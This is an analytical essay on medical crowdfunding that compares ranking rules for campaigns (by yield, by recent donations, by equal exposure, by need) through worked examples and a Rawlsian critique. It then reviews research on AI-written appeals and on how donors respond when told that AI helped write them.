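The finding that most donors stop at four campaigns probably depends on screen size and how much of each story the screen shows. *Screen Set Size and Charitable Giving* (Hilmy, Lim and Riyanto, 2026) shows how much layout can matter, using an experiment on Bagirata, an Indonesian site where people gave directly to workers who had lost income during the COVID-19 pandemic. Bagirata verifies applicants, then randomly selects which of them to display. The experiment assigned each of 2,405 visits to a layout with three, eight or ten people per screen.

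Visitors who saw eight people at a time made 0.26 more donations on average than those who saw ten. The share of visitors who gave at all did not differ significantly, so the extra donations seem to have come mainly from people who gave more than once. Showing three people did not increase donations compared with ten. Visitors shown three asked for a new screen about 1.8 more times on average than those shown ten, but still saw fewer people in total. A platform therefore can't assume that a shorter list will increase donations just because donors consider few options.

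Position also mattered: people at the beginning and end of the screen were more likely to receive a donation than those in the middle. This does not fit a model in which donors simply start at the top and stop partway down. The last person may stand out on a short screen, but most visitors to a list of thousands of campaigns never reach the end.

Random display on Bagirata also did not make donations equal. Breadwinners with dependent children were 0.7 percentage points more likely to receive a gift from a given visitor, and people who worked in education were 1.3 points more likely. Each additional 50 words in an appeal was associated with a 0.5-point increase in that likelihood. Donors would still prefer some patients to others on a medical platform that gave every campaign the same exposure.

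None of these studies shows how much of the money raised through promotion is new rather than diverted from other campaigns. That requires assigning promotion to whole groups of donors and counting everything they give. In *Does Online Fundraising Increase Charitable Giving?*, researchers randomly chose which of almost 8,000 German postal codes would see Save the Children's fundraising videos on Facebook, then tracked donations from each postal code to Save the Children and to other charities. A crowdfunding platform could do the same by changing its front page in randomly chosen cities and adding up what people there gave to all campaigns, including those it had moved down.

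## What ranking for donations does to the distribution of money

Suppose a platform wants its front page to bring in as much money as possible. It can score each campaign by its *yield*, the average amount a stranger gives per view:

yield = conversion rate × average gift

If 2% of the strangers who see a campaign donate and the average gift is $50, the yield is $1.00 per stranger. The platform lists campaigns from the highest yield to the lowest.

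A short calculation shows why this order raises the most. Take two campaigns with yields y₁ and y₂, where y₁ is larger, and two positions that get v₁ and v₂ views, where v₁ is larger. With the higher-yield campaign on top, the two raise y₁v₁ + y₂v₂. If they trade places, they raise y₁v₂ + y₂v₁. The difference is

(y₁ − y₂) × (v₁ − v₂)

which is always positive, so a list with a lower-yield campaign above a higher-yield one can be improved by swapping them. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, derive the same result for rankings in general. Search engineers have followed a version of it for decades, listing results in order of how likely they are to be relevant.

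The formula does not include medical need. A patient with a $60,000 bill and a patient with a $2,000 bill get the same score if strangers respond to them equally. Need affects the ranking only if it makes people more likely to give or makes them give more.

Ranking campaigns by the donations they attract would give some weight to medical need, but also to the prestige of the patient's university. In *Is Deservingness Merit-based or Need-based?*, Chen (2023) scraped 144,000 campaigns from Qingsongchou and compared gifts that the same donor made to different patients, which largely removes the effect of rich patients having rich friends. Donors responded only moderately to the medical expenses in the story. They gave about RMB 2.4 more to a young adult at one of China's top 30 colleges than to one at a college ranked below 800th, a difference equal to 24% of the median donation. In a survey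 experiment that randomly assigned colleges and expenses, higher-ranked colleges and higher expenses both made people more willing to give, but need mattered more relative to college than it had on the real site. Chen suggests this is because the short experimental appeals included less other information about the patient's situation.

Gifts from a patient's friends can also inflate the score. If the platform counts them along with gifts from strangers, a well-connected patient will rank above a less connected one whom strangers like just as much.

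### How much does a more equal order cost?

In an invented example, 10,000 strangers visit a page that lists four campaigns, and each looks at one. The campaign in first place gets 5,000 views, and the next three get 2,500, 1,500 and 1,000. The campaigns have also received money from friends, and that amount doesn't depend on the order of the list.

| Campaign | From friends | Yield | Total with highest yield first | Total with lowest yield first |
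|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6,000 | $1.10 | $11,500 | $7,100 |
| B | $3,000 | $1.05 | $5,625 | $4,575 |
| C | $1,000 | $1.00 | $2,500 | $3,500 |
| D | $200 | $0.95 | $1,150 | $4,950 |
| Strangers' gifts to all four | | | $10,575 | $9,925 |

Reversing the order reduces what strangers give by $650, or 6%, and more than quadruples D's total. D's yield is only 14% below A's, but ranking by yield gives D a fifth as many views as A.

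Ranking by yield leaves the shares no more unequal than friends' gifts alone would have. A's share falls from 59% of the friends' money to 55% of the final total, because even last place brings D some gifts. But the dollar gap between A and D widens from $5,800 to $10,350.

Now suppose that strangers' responses differ more, with yields of $2.00, $1.20, $0.90 and $0.60. Ranking by yield raises $14,950 and leaves A with $16,000 and D with $800. The reverse order raises $9,050, or 39% less, and leaves A with $8,000 and D with $3,200.

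Reversing the list swaps A with D and B with C. By the swap formula, this loses $0.15 × 4,000 + $0.05 × 1,000 = $650 with the close yields and $1.40 × 4,000 + $0.30 × 1,000 = $5,900 with the wider ones. *The Price of Fairness*, by Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, uses its title as the name for this kind of loss, measured as a share of the most that any allocation could produce. Full reversal loses more than any other order, so 6% and 39% are upper limits for these four campaigns. The small revenue loss in the simulations by Huang and colleagues suggests that Qingsongchou is closer to the first case.

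Strangers gave Ruth's campaign only 6 cents per view, so a real page might need many more visitors to raise the sums in the example. Strangers also supply about half of all the money in the example, which is probably too high a share for China, where an industry insider told Chen that more than 80% of donations come through WeChat. If strangers on the page supplied only a fifth of the total, D would receive about $430 under the ranking by yield and $1,350 under the reverse order. The order would still matter a great deal to D, but much less to A.

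### When recent donations decide the order

A platform may rank campaigns by how much money they recently received, as 4fund does in its "Popular Today" list, instead of by estimated yield. Donations from friends then move a campaign up the list, where more strangers see it.

In this example, the friends' gifts are the same as before, but strangers now slightly prefer the campaigns with fewer friends, so the yields are $0.95 for A, $1.00 for B, $1.05 for C and $1.10 for D. All the friends give before the first round. In each round, 10,000 strangers visit, and the platform ranks the campaigns by how much they received in the previous period.

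| Campaign | From friends | Strangers, round 1 | Strangers, round 2 | Total | Total if ranked by yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6,000 | $4,750 | $4,750 | $15,500 | $7,900 |
| B | $3,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| C | $1,000 | $1,575 | $1,575 | $4,150 | $6,250 |
| D | $200 | $1,100 | $1,100 | $2,400 | $11,200 |

Friends' gifts put A first in round 1. Those gifts no longer count in round 2, but A stays first because it had the most views in round 1. D stays last although strangers like it best. A ranking by yield would have distributed the money more equally and earned the platform more, since strangers would have given $21,150 over the two rounds instead of $19,850.

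A campaign can overtake the one above it only if its advantage in yield is larger than the other's advantage in views. Second place gets 2,500 views and third place 1,500, so C would need more than 1.67 times B's yield to pass it. D would need more than five times A's yield to move from last place to first. The model leaves out the tendency of early gifts to attract later ones, which would make A's lead harder to overcome. Van de Rijt and colleagues found this tendency on Kickstarter.

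Researchers have observed similar patterns on other kinds of sites. In an experiment on trending posts, *The Ranking Effect* (2025) found that the top post received a disproportionate share of attention whatever it contained. The paper suggests shuffling the top posts occasionally, but acknowledges that platforms may want a more predictable feed. It also describes an earlier experiment in which separate groups of listeners saw songs ranked by downloads. Listening became more unequal, and song quality explained only part of the differences.

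Evidence on how ranking affects the distribution of money is weaker. Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato (2025), in *"Rich-Get-Richer"?*, found that earnings on Patreon, where fans pay creators, are about as concentrated as income from capital and more concentrated than wages. They think a plausible cause is the ranking algorithms on the sites where creators find their fans, but that differences in fans' willingness to pay may matter just as much.

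### Fairness of exposure

Computer scientists who study ranking have proposed dividing views more evenly, an approach they call *fairness of exposure*. Singh and Joachims define an item's exposure as

exposure of i = sum over positions j of [probability that i is in position j × share of people who look at position j]

The probabilities matter because the platform can draw a new order for each visitor. In the example, the four positions get 50%, 25%, 15% and 10% of views. If every campaign has an equal chance of each position, each averages 25% of views over many visitors, which is fair even though no single page is.

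The simplest rule gives everyone equal exposure. Another makes exposure proportional to merit:

exposure of A ÷ merit of A = exposure of D ÷ merit of D

On a shopping site, merit usually means relevance to the user. If a crowdfunding platform measured merit by yield, the rules would compare as follows.

| Rule | Strangers' gifts, close yields | D's share of views | Strangers' gifts, wide yields | D's share of views |
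|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest yield first | $10,575 | 10% | $14,950 | 10% |
| Proportional to yield | $10,280 | 23% | $14,064 | 13% |
| Equal exposure | $10,250 | 25% | $11,750 | 25% |
| Lowest yield first | $9,925 | 50% | $9,050 | 50% |

Proportional exposure raises 3% less money when the yields are close and 6% less when they are far apart. It prevents a small difference in yield from becoming a large difference in views, but it does little to help a patient whom strangers don't want to support.

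Singh and Joachims give a similar example with six job applicants. Employers find the three men relevant 78% to 80% of the time and the three women 75% to 77% of the time. Sorting by relevance puts all the men first. The women then get about 45% less exposure by the paper's formula, although Singh and Joachims report 30%. Giving both groups equal average exposure makes the ranking only 0.4% less useful. If the women were relevant 1% to 3% of the time, the same rule would make the ranking much less useful. A rule for groups can also leave large differences inside each group. For example, a platform could give poor and rich counties equal average exposure and still show the same few campaigns from each.

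Researchers disagree about whether a fair ranking should consider merit. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that some definitions of fairness include merit and others deliberately leave it out. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, object that nobody has justified making exposure proportional to merit rather than, say, to its square. They also point out that views from people with no interest in the item are worth little.

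Their small example has two items, two users and one visible position per user. Item 1 is relevant to the first user with probability 0.8 and to the second with probability 0.5. For item 2, the weaker item, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.4. A ranking with proportional exposure, which is meant to be fair, can give 70% of the second user's attention to item 2 and none of the first user's. Item 2's expected benefit is then 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, less than the 0.35 it would get under a random order.

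Saito and Joachims propose two tests instead. No item should stand to benefit more from another item's positions than from its own, and no item should benefit less than it would under a random order. They choose the ranking that maximizes the product of all the items' benefits, which meets both tests at least approximately. When every visitor has the same tastes, as in the four-campaign example, maximizing the product of strangers' gifts gives each campaign exactly 25% of the views. The method is more useful when tastes differ, because the platform can then show each patient's campaign to the people most likely to help.

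### Four objectives compared

None of these rules depends on the size of the patient's bill. In the example with close yields, suppose A needs $7,000 for treatment, B $5,000, C $4,000 and D $10,000. After the friends' gifts, A is still short by $1,000, B by $2,000, C by $3,000 and D by $9,800. A platform could rank for total donations, give equal exposure, put the largest shortfall first, or try to fully fund as many patients as possible.

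| Objective | Order | Strangers' gifts | Patients with enough | Money that goes toward the four bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total donations | A, B, C, D | $10,575 | 2 | $15,650 |
| Equal exposure | Random for each visitor | $10,250 | 2 | $18,075 |
| Need | D, C, B, A | $9,925 | 1 | $20,025 |
| Number reaching a useful sum | C, B, A, D | $10,225 | 3 | $17,150 |

The last column counts money from friends and strangers, up to the amount of each patient's bill. Ranking for total donations raises the most but does worst on this measure, because A receives $4,500 more than the treatment costs. Ranking by need covers the largest share of the bills, but only A can pay in full, and D is still $5,050 short. If a hospital won't operate without full payment, D's extra money may not pay for any treatment. The last rule gets three patients to their target by not trying to cover D's bill, which is the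 largest.

Ranking for **total donations** requires only a record of views and gifts, which every platform already has. Organizers can game it by exaggerating their stories or by asking friends to reach the campaign through the front page so that they look like strangers. If recent gifts count directly toward rank, an organizer could have a relative donate money that the family later returns. In the two-round example, a gift of $2,001 would lift C above B at the start and bring it $1,050 more from strangers in the first round. The fees on that gift would be about $58 at GoFundMe's U.S. rates.

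Equal exposure is the easiest to run, because the platform needs only a list of campaigns and a count of views. But a family could get twice its share of views by opening two campaigns for one patient, so the platform would have to find duplicates.

Ranking by need takes much more information, because a platform would have to know the bill, what insurance pays, and the family's income and savings. Organizers could overstate the bill, hide savings, or ask friends to give in cash so that the shortfall looks larger. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026), a formal framework for comparing definitions of fairness, defines equity as each person receiving at least what they need, and gives the example of Australia's child care subsidy, which varies with a family's income. No order can meet that standard here, since the four bills total $26,000 and the campaigns together raise at most $20,775. *Equity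 vs. Equality* (Tu, Su and colleagues, 2026) proposes a weaker standard for online sellers with different goals, in which everyone's gain is the same proportion of an expected amount. The example can't meet this standard either, since A's friends have already covered 86% of the bill and first place would bring D to only 50%.

To maximize the number of patients who reach a useful sum, the platform needs to know that sum and predict what each campaign will raise in each position. It can't rely on the organizer's goal to determine the sum. Chen reports that organizers on Qingsongchou can change their goal at any time and keep the money whether or not they reach it, and that they often increase the goal when donations are about to exceed it. If reaching a low goal earned a better position, organizers would ask for less than they needed or split one bill into several campaigns.

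A platform could also balance the total raised against how evenly it is distributed. *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (2021) does this with a concave function, which values an extra dollar less the more the recipient already has. With the square root, which is one such function, the sum over the four totals is higher for the reverse order when yields are close (281 against 266) and higher for the ranking by yield when they are far apart (281 against 272). Logarithms, which give even more weight to those with little, favor the reverse order in both cases. Whoever chooses the function has to decide explicitly how much more a dollar is worth to D than to A.

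### The Rawlsian criticism

*The Ethicality of Welfare Crowdfunding* (Moysidou and Fotaki, 2024) argues that GoFundMe distributes money unjustly. It relies on the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own wealth, talents, race or sex. He thought they would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second allows inequalities only if people with equal talent and motivation have equal access to positions, and if the inequalities benefit the least advantaged. Philosophers usually call this last condition the *difference principle*.

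In their view, GoFundMe respects liberty because anyone can ask for money or give it, but it fails the least advantaged. Money goes disproportionately to people who are White, educated and well connected. Donors often copy earlier donors and lack the expertise to judge a treatment, and the platform puts a campaign's appeal before the severity of the need. A just society also needs public rules, but GoFundMe does not explain how it chooses which campaigns to promote. Moysidou and Fotaki add that stories of individual bad luck may draw attention away from the failures of public insurance and weaken pressure for reform.

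They illustrate the personal harm with Mary, an imaginary young mother who has melanoma and no insurance. If a hospital turns her away, she can blame the system. If her campaign fails, she may conclude that society as a whole thinks she is unworthy. Rawls considered self-respect perhaps the most important of the goods society distributes. In the four-campaign example, D could easily draw the same conclusion as Mary from $950 in gifts. An organizer who could see the number of views would know that the average person who saw D's page gave 86% as much as the average person who saw A's.

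The difference principle, applied to the money from this one page, favors the reverse order. The patient with the least ends up with $3,500 instead of $1,150 when yields are close, and with $3,200 instead of $800 when they are wide. The 39% loss does not change this result, because the principle gives priority to the person who has least. Many people would find that loss too large. Moysidou and Fotaki cite experiments in which people asked to choose principles from behind a similar veil preferred to balance the needs of the badly off against what others had earned.

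But the principle allows an unequal ranking if the extra money reaches the poorest patients. Crowdfunding researchers writing for URevolution recommend that platforms highlight disadvantaged groups and pool some donations, as the medical charity Watsi does. Suppose the platform ranks by the wide yields, puts 30% of strangers' gifts into a pool, and uses the pool to bring C and D up to the same total. A then has $13,000, B $5,100, and C and D $3,525 each. All four do better than under the reverse order. This works only if donors accept pooling, and the advantage would disappear if they gave 39% less because of it.

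Philosophers also disagree about whether Rawls's principles apply to companies. He meant them for the *basic structure*, the main institutions that distribute rights and opportunities, and generally treated firms as private associations outside it. Some philosophers include only institutions that people can't leave, such as governments. Others include any institution that profoundly affects people's lives. Moysidou and Fotaki accept that GoFundMe is outside the basic structure, because patients can seek help elsewhere. The freedom to leave is of little use, however, to a patient with no other source of help. Moysidou and Fotaki argue that GoFundMe has duties of justice anyway, since it distributes money for care that the American state fails to provide.

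They propose that platforms disclose more and state plainly that donations follow donors' preferences. They also propose that policymakers consider limiting details about race, gender, education and professional success in appeals, but they do not want to ban crowdfunding. Chen's results suggest that leaving out the name of a patient's college would remove one advantage unrelated to the medical bill.

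### Three replies

Donors' freedom to give to whomever they like is a good reason not to force them to support D or pool their gifts without telling them, but it is a weak defense of any particular order. In the example, every stranger chooses freely under both rankings, and no ranking affects the $10,200 from friends. The ranking changes which campaign a stranger sees. A donor who would gladly have helped D but never scrolled that far has not chosen A over D. The argument is stronger when yields differ widely, because the reverse order then shows most visitors a campaign they are less inclined to support and makes them search for the ones they would prefer.

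In the table of objectives, ranking for total donations brings in $650 more than ranking by need but puts $4,375 less toward the bills. This weakens the argument that ranking for donations helps more people because it raises more money. Crowdfunding as a whole has helped many people, and researchers who criticize its inequality wrote in the Times Colonist that it had let tens of thousands afford care and had saved lives. Those benefits are a reason to have crowdfunding, but they don't justify putting A first.

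That result depends on A having more money than the treatment costs. If A's bill were $20,000 and yields were wide, ranking by yield would put $4,900 more toward the four bills than the reverse order, and ranking by need would also put A first. Surpluses like A's may be uncommon, since only 9.2% of the campaigns in Yu and colleagues' data reached their goal within 90 days. Large totals can also go to few people. North Carolina Health News published the researchers' warning that this concentration probably worsens economic inequality, because better-off users tend to raise more.

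A larger total today might also pay for growth that brings more visitors later. But the page would need five times as many visitors for D to receive as much from strangers when ranked last as when ranked first.

Platforms can verify parts of a patient's need, which partly answers the most practical objection, that they can't verify need. Waterdrop's platform reviews a case before the organizer shares it, according to *How Medical Crowdfunding Helps People?*, and Chen describes checks of medical documents on Qingsongchou, along with endorsements from friends and relatives. But a diagnosis is much easier to confirm than a family's savings, and donors lose more money to a mistake when the case gets more exposure. If D's story were false, strangers would lose $950 if D were ranked last and $4,750 if D were ranked first.

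This is a strong objection to ranking by detailed financial need, but not to every alternative. Equal exposure requires no information about need and reduces strangers' gifts by 3% when yields are close. A platform can also see from its own records which campaigns have received little from friends, and in the example, moving those up produces the same order as ranking by the unpaid bill. The two orders could differ in practice, because a patient with few online friends may have good insurance. The platform could limit that risk by checking documents only for the campaigns it is about to move to the top.

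## AI-written appeals and donors' responses

AI writing tools can affect how many people donate after opening a campaign. GoFundMe has offered AI help with titles and stories since at least July 2024, when its chief executive described the tools in *GoFundMe CEO Tim Cadogan is revolutionizing crowdfunding with a conscience* (Vanham, 2024). By the end of 2025, organizers were using AI assistance for 80% of the site's fundraiser titles, according to *The AI Revolution is Here* (2025), an article GoFundMe paid to publish.

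### What GoFundMe's coach does

In March 2026 GoFundMe launched its "smart fundraising coach" in the United States. Dana could tell it about Ruth's lymphoma in a chat, and it would draft a story, offer several titles, help her pick a photograph and suggest a goal based on the company's data. Once the page was live, the coach would recommend whom to send the link to, which social media to use, when to follow up and how to thank donors. It would also write posts for her to share and send her reminders by text message and email. The fundraising site JustGiving launched a similar coach in Britain two months later, as Civil Society's *JustGiving launches ‘UK’s first’ AI fundraising coach* (2026) reports.

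GoFundMe counts more than 80 million uses of its AI tools. One organizer may account for several uses by asking for more than one set of titles, and some of the tools are for nonprofits. The company expects the coach to bring in an additional $125 million in the United States in 2026, about 5% of the roughly $2.6 billion that donors give through the site worldwide each year. GoFundMe's users start more than 8,000 campaigns a day, or about 2.9 million a year, so the extra money would average about $43 per campaign.

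Between 65% and 75% of the early users GoFundMe surveyed said the coach made them feel less stressed, less alone and more confident. Many people find it painful to ask for money, so this is a benefit even if the coach doesn't help them raise more.

### Did the coach cause the extra donations?

GoFundMe's forecast relies on early results, in which campaigns created with the coach raised more money and did better on early donations and engagement. But organizers who use the coach may differ from those who don't.

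Energetic organizers with many friends may be more likely to use the coach, and they would raise more even if it had no effect. If the coach instead mainly attracted people who struggle to write, a simple comparison of users and non-users would understate its effect.

Early donations also don't reliably predict the final total. A reminder might lead Ruth's cousin to give in the first week instead of the third, which raises the early total but brings Ruth no more money.

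The same doubts apply to titles. GoFundMe's chief executive, Tim Cadogan, told Fast Company that most users adopt a suggested title and that these typically do better than titles people write themselves (QOSHE's *GoFundMe launches AI fundraising coach to help people raise more money* (2026) reproduces the article). But four out of five titles involve AI, so the people who write their own are an unusual minority. Some may be in a hurry, which could also affect how much they raise.

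Random assignment would remove this problem, and GoFundMe can run controlled tests. Its *Upsell nudge increases recurring giving with minimal conversion impact* describes one from the summer of 2025, which compared donors who saw a prompt to give monthly with donors who did not. The prompt increased the conversion rate for monthly gifts by 37.9% and reduced overall conversion by 0.24%. GoFundMe mentions no such test in its announcement of the coach.

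Even a randomized test of the coach could count diverted money as new money, as a test of front-page promotion can. If the coach prompts Dana to post more often, some members of her church may give to Ruth instead of another patient in the congregation. If both patients' organizers used the coach, Ruth's advantage might disappear.

### Comparing AI and human appeals

Larry Xu of Marquette University and his colleagues collected more than 900 medical stories from GoFundMe and had ChatGPT rewrite each one to make it more effective. The rewrites were 37% shorter, according to Marquette University's *How AI can help — and hurt — when people fundraise*. They were also 8% more analytical, 10.5% more emotional and 16% more likely to use goal-directed language about money, but they scored 15.4% lower on a measure of authenticity.

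Text-analysis software, not donors, produced these scores. The authenticity score is based on signs of spontaneous, sometimes flawed communication, which editing tends to remove. A 300-word story would shrink to about 190 words, and the cuts might include details that only someone who knows Ruth would think to mention.

Actual donations are better evidence. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments, with analysis plans published in advance. Each participant read six short social media posts for six cancer research charities. People had written three of the posts and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 the other three, but participants did not know which were which. They could keep a 10-cent bonus or divide it among themselves and the charities.

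| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 658 | 642 |
| Human writers | 16 students trained in behavioral science | 164 members of the public, with $10 prizes for the most effective posts |
| Share of the bonus given to each AI post | 14.2% | 13.3% |
| Share given to each human post | 12.7% | 10.5% |

The AI posts therefore received about 12% more than the human posts in the first experiment (0.15 cents per post) and 27% more in the second (0.28 cents). Because each participant had a fixed budget and saw both kinds of post, some of the extra money probably would have gone to the other charities on the page. The experiments show that AI posts receive more when shown alongside human posts, but not that people give more in total when AI writes all the appeals.

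The human writers were amateurs, like most organizers of medical campaigns, so that part of the comparison is fair. But they had no personal connection to the charities, and the posts were limited to 280 characters, whereas Dana has known Ruth all her life and can write as much as she likes.

### What a tool would learn from successful campaigns

GoFundMe says its coach draws on data from millions of fundraisers. A tool that imitates successful campaigns will copy whatever they have in common, including features that did not help them raise money.

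For *Building Persuasive Stories with Emotion Sequences*, Knight, Liu and Kornish (2025) collected 14,114 medical pitches from GoFundMe and used a language model to label the emotions in the first and second half of each. A pitch might begin with sadness about a diagnosis and end with caring, by describing how much the patient means to her family. They then compared how much of their goals campaigns with different emotion sequences had raised, holding constant the goal, the length of the text, how positive its tone was and how long the page had been up.

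To test whether the patterns caused the differences, Knight and colleagues picked 40 pitches at random, ten for each of four emotional patterns, and had each pitch rewritten to fit its pattern. Ordinary online participants wrote one set, GPT-4 wrote another, and participants who could start from GPT-4's draft wrote the third. Other participants rated how moved they were on a scale from 1 to 10. The table compares the original campaigns' results with the change in rating after a rewrite.

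| Pattern | Share of goal raised on GoFundMe | Person alone | GPT-4 alone | Person with GPT-4's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, then caring | 23% higher | −0.58 | +0.75 | +0.70 |
| Caring throughout | 14% higher | No clear change | +0.51 | +0.26 |
| Sadness, then neutral | 15% higher | −0.32 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Neutral, then fear | 65% lower | −0.42 | +0.56 | +0.24 |

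A tool trained on the GoFundMe results would correctly recommend moving from sadness to caring. But it would also recommend neutral endings, which did not help in the experiment, and advise against fearful ones, which did help. Knight and colleagues suggest that organizers may write fearful endings because they already have good reason to expect failure. The 65% figure is also uncertain, because only about 35 of the 14,114 pitches ended in fear.

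When GPT-4 polished ten pitches with no instructions about emotion, readers found the new versions no more moving than the originals. Even in this test, pitches that people rewrote without AI scored about half a point lower than the originals.

Some of GPT-4's success when it worked alone came from changing the facts. When Knight and colleagues excluded rewrites that added or dropped important information, GPT-4's effects shrank, and several were no longer statistically significant. The results for people who used GPT-4's draft barely changed. GoFundMe's terms would make Dana responsible for any detail the software invented, so she has a strong reason to edit its draft.

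The gain in money is probably modest. In a separate sample of 50 campaigns, each extra point on the "moved" scale was associated with raising a share of the goal about 9% larger. If that link is causal, the 0.70-point gain from switching from sadness to caring would increase the money raised by about 6%. Ratings of how well written a pitch was did not reliably predict the share of the goal it raised.

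Other patterns could make a tool's recommendations unreliable in the same way. In *Moral Framing and Online Fundraising Outcomes*, Kim and Hemphill (2026) found that GoFundMe appeals in the Emergency and Memorial categories received more donations when they stressed harm to the person seeking help. Appeals to group loyalty were also associated with more donations. These may work best for organizers who already belong to a large, close community, so a tool that recommended them to everyone might not help organizers without one.

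Suggested goals could also disadvantage poorer patients. GoFundMe bases its suggestions on past successful fundraisers. If "successful" means reaching the goal, those fundraisers will tend to have lower goals, which are easier to reach. If the software also compares each new campaign with earlier ones from similar places, it could suggest lower goals to patients in poor counties than to patients elsewhere with the same bill.

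### When donors learn that AI wrote the appeal

*When Transparency Is Costly* (Xu, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment on medical appeals with 601 participants. Each participant read a text written by a human or by AI, and only some in each group were told which. Among those who weren't told, the AI text aroused as much empathy as the human one, and participants could not tell the two apart. Disclosing AI involvement reduced donations by 22.5%. *To believe or not to believe?*, which appears to analyze the same experiment, found that disclosure reduced participants' reasoned and emotional trust.

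To offset a 22.5% loss from disclosure, the AI text would have to raise 29% more than the organizer's own text when its AI use is undisclosed (1.29 × 0.775 ≈ 1). Both advantages that Caffier and colleagues measured are slightly smaller than that. An organizer who uses AI therefore has a financial reason not to disclose it, which Xu calls ethically paradoxical because donors punish honesty.

The loss was larger on Kickstarter, which began requiring creators to disclose their use of AI in August 2023. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, compared projects that involved AI with other projects before and after the rule. They estimated that the rule reduced the money AI projects raised by 39.8% and their number of backers by 23.9%. This assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the rule. If backers were turning against AI in creative work for other reasons,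 the estimate attributes part of that change to the rule.

Kickstarter backers were also judging more than the text, because a project's use of AI can affect what they receive, as when AI illustrates a book. Wang and Liang found larger losses for projects that used AI more heavily, and in a follow-up experiment people thought the creators of such projects were less competent. Ruth's donors will not receive anything that AI made. They need to believe Dana, whether or not they think she is a skilled writer.

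How an organizer explains the use of AI also matters. On Kickstarter, detailed and sincere disclosures reduced the loss, while very enthusiastic ones increased it. In the follow-up experiments, enthusiasm made people more suspicious that the creator was exaggerating what AI did for the project. A statement such as "I used AI to shorten this, and Ruth checked every fact" might therefore cost Dana less than a bare label, but no one has tested such a statement on a medical campaign.

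Three experiments by Thomas Talhelm of Chicago Booth and colleagues at Renmin University seem to contradict the finding that disclosure hurts. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Fundraisers*, examines whether appeals work better in the first person ("I lost my home") or the third ("She lost her home"). In the first experiment, according to Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?*, 345 people read about a fictional girl with a serious illness and could donate any part of 100 tokens, which the researchers later converted into money.

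| Fundraiser | First person | Third person |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 69.8 tokens | 44.8 tokens |
| Human | 50.2 tokens | 74.7 tokens |

Talhelm had expected a first-person appeal from AI to seem strange, but it raised 25 tokens more than the third-person version. An experiment with 355 people about a student with medical debt found the same pattern, which was explained by differences in empathy, not credibility. In the last experiment, 663 people read about a disaster, and the pattern disappeared when the appeal described an anonymous group instead of a named person.

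Participants always knew whether an appeal came from AI or a human, so the table can't show how disclosure affected donations. If the four groups were equal in size, the AI appeals averaged 57.3 tokens, 8% less than the 62.5 for human ones. AI fundraisers came close to the best human result when they used the right voice but did far worse when they used the wrong one. According to Chicago Booth, AI messages designed to pass as human performed worse than openly AI ones, which conflicts with Xu's result.

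The findings may conflict partly because the AI played different roles. Xu's participants learned that AI was involved in writing what looked like a personal plea, which could make the plea seem insincere. In Talhelm's experiments, an AI openly asked for help on someone's behalf, so participants had no reason to feel misled. They also rated human fundraisers as more manipulative than AI ones. Dana's case is closer to Xu's, because a donor expects a niece to speak for herself. But neither set of experiments tested what happens if she writes a page about "my aunt" herself and uses the coach only to tidy it.

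The penalty may also change as AI writing becomes more common. If four out of five pages carried the same label, the label would no longer put Dana at a disadvantage to most other organizers, but it could still reduce giving to every page that carried it.

### A writing tool on a whole platform

In October 2023, the petition site Change.org fully launched an AI tool in the United States, Britain and Canada that drafts a petition from a short description. Australians got the tool eleven weeks later. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) compared the countries before the launch and during those eleven weeks, using 1.5 million petitions. This measures the tool's effect on the whole platform, which avoids the problem of comparing people who chose to use it with people who didn't.

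The researchers estimate that AI wrote more than half of the petitions in the countries with access. The median petition grew by 54 words, or 49%, and the petitions became about 23% more similar to one another. Independent raters found petitions written with access to the tool better written and more persuasive. But the share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days did not rise. It changed by an estimated −2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to 1.3), so a large improvement is very unlikely.

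Corpus and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The drafts may have lacked substance, and titles did become less specific. Readers may have suspected that AI was used, although Change.org did not tell them so at the time. Or people may have felt less attached to their petitions, and shared them less, because they had put less effort into writing them.

The last explanation is the most important for medical campaigns, which depend heavily on sharing. GoFundMe's coach may have an advantage here because it reminds organizers to share, whereas the Change.org tool only wrote drafts. If the coach does raise more money, that may be due more to its reminders than to its writing. Donors may also read more carefully than petition signers, because donating costs money.

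### Who gains from writing help?

AI could reduce inequality in funding by helping people who write badly catch up with people who write well. But it could increase inequality if it mostly helps organizers who already have friends to ask, because a better page makes little difference if few people open it.

Researchers have often cited the hope that AI-written appeals could help less successful campaigns catch up. The most direct support on GoFundMe is a simulation using campaigns for small businesses, not patients. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Unlock Crowdfunding Success for Small Businesses*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict which of 11,274 business campaigns from 2020 had received any money. GPT-4 then rewrote 500 descriptions to express gratitude, explain the urgency and mention matching grants. The predicted chance of receiving money rose from 25.1%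 to 41.1% for campaigns that had raised nothing, but only from 50.2% to 53.5% for those that had raised something.

No donor gave money in this simulation. The model had learned that successful campaigns tend to express gratitude, so it gave higher scores to descriptions that expressed more of it. Knight and colleagues' experiment shows how such patterns can fail when tested. Ye and colleagues also asked people to compare the texts, and 83% preferred the rewritten version, but on Change.org better-rated texts did not bring better results.

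The experiment on emotions gives the catch-up prediction some support, since ordinary people wrote more moving pitches with GPT-4's help than without it. The evidence from Change.org counts against the prediction. Among 2,697 people whose first petition had received no comment within a month, those with access to the AI tool did no better on their second petition than those without it.

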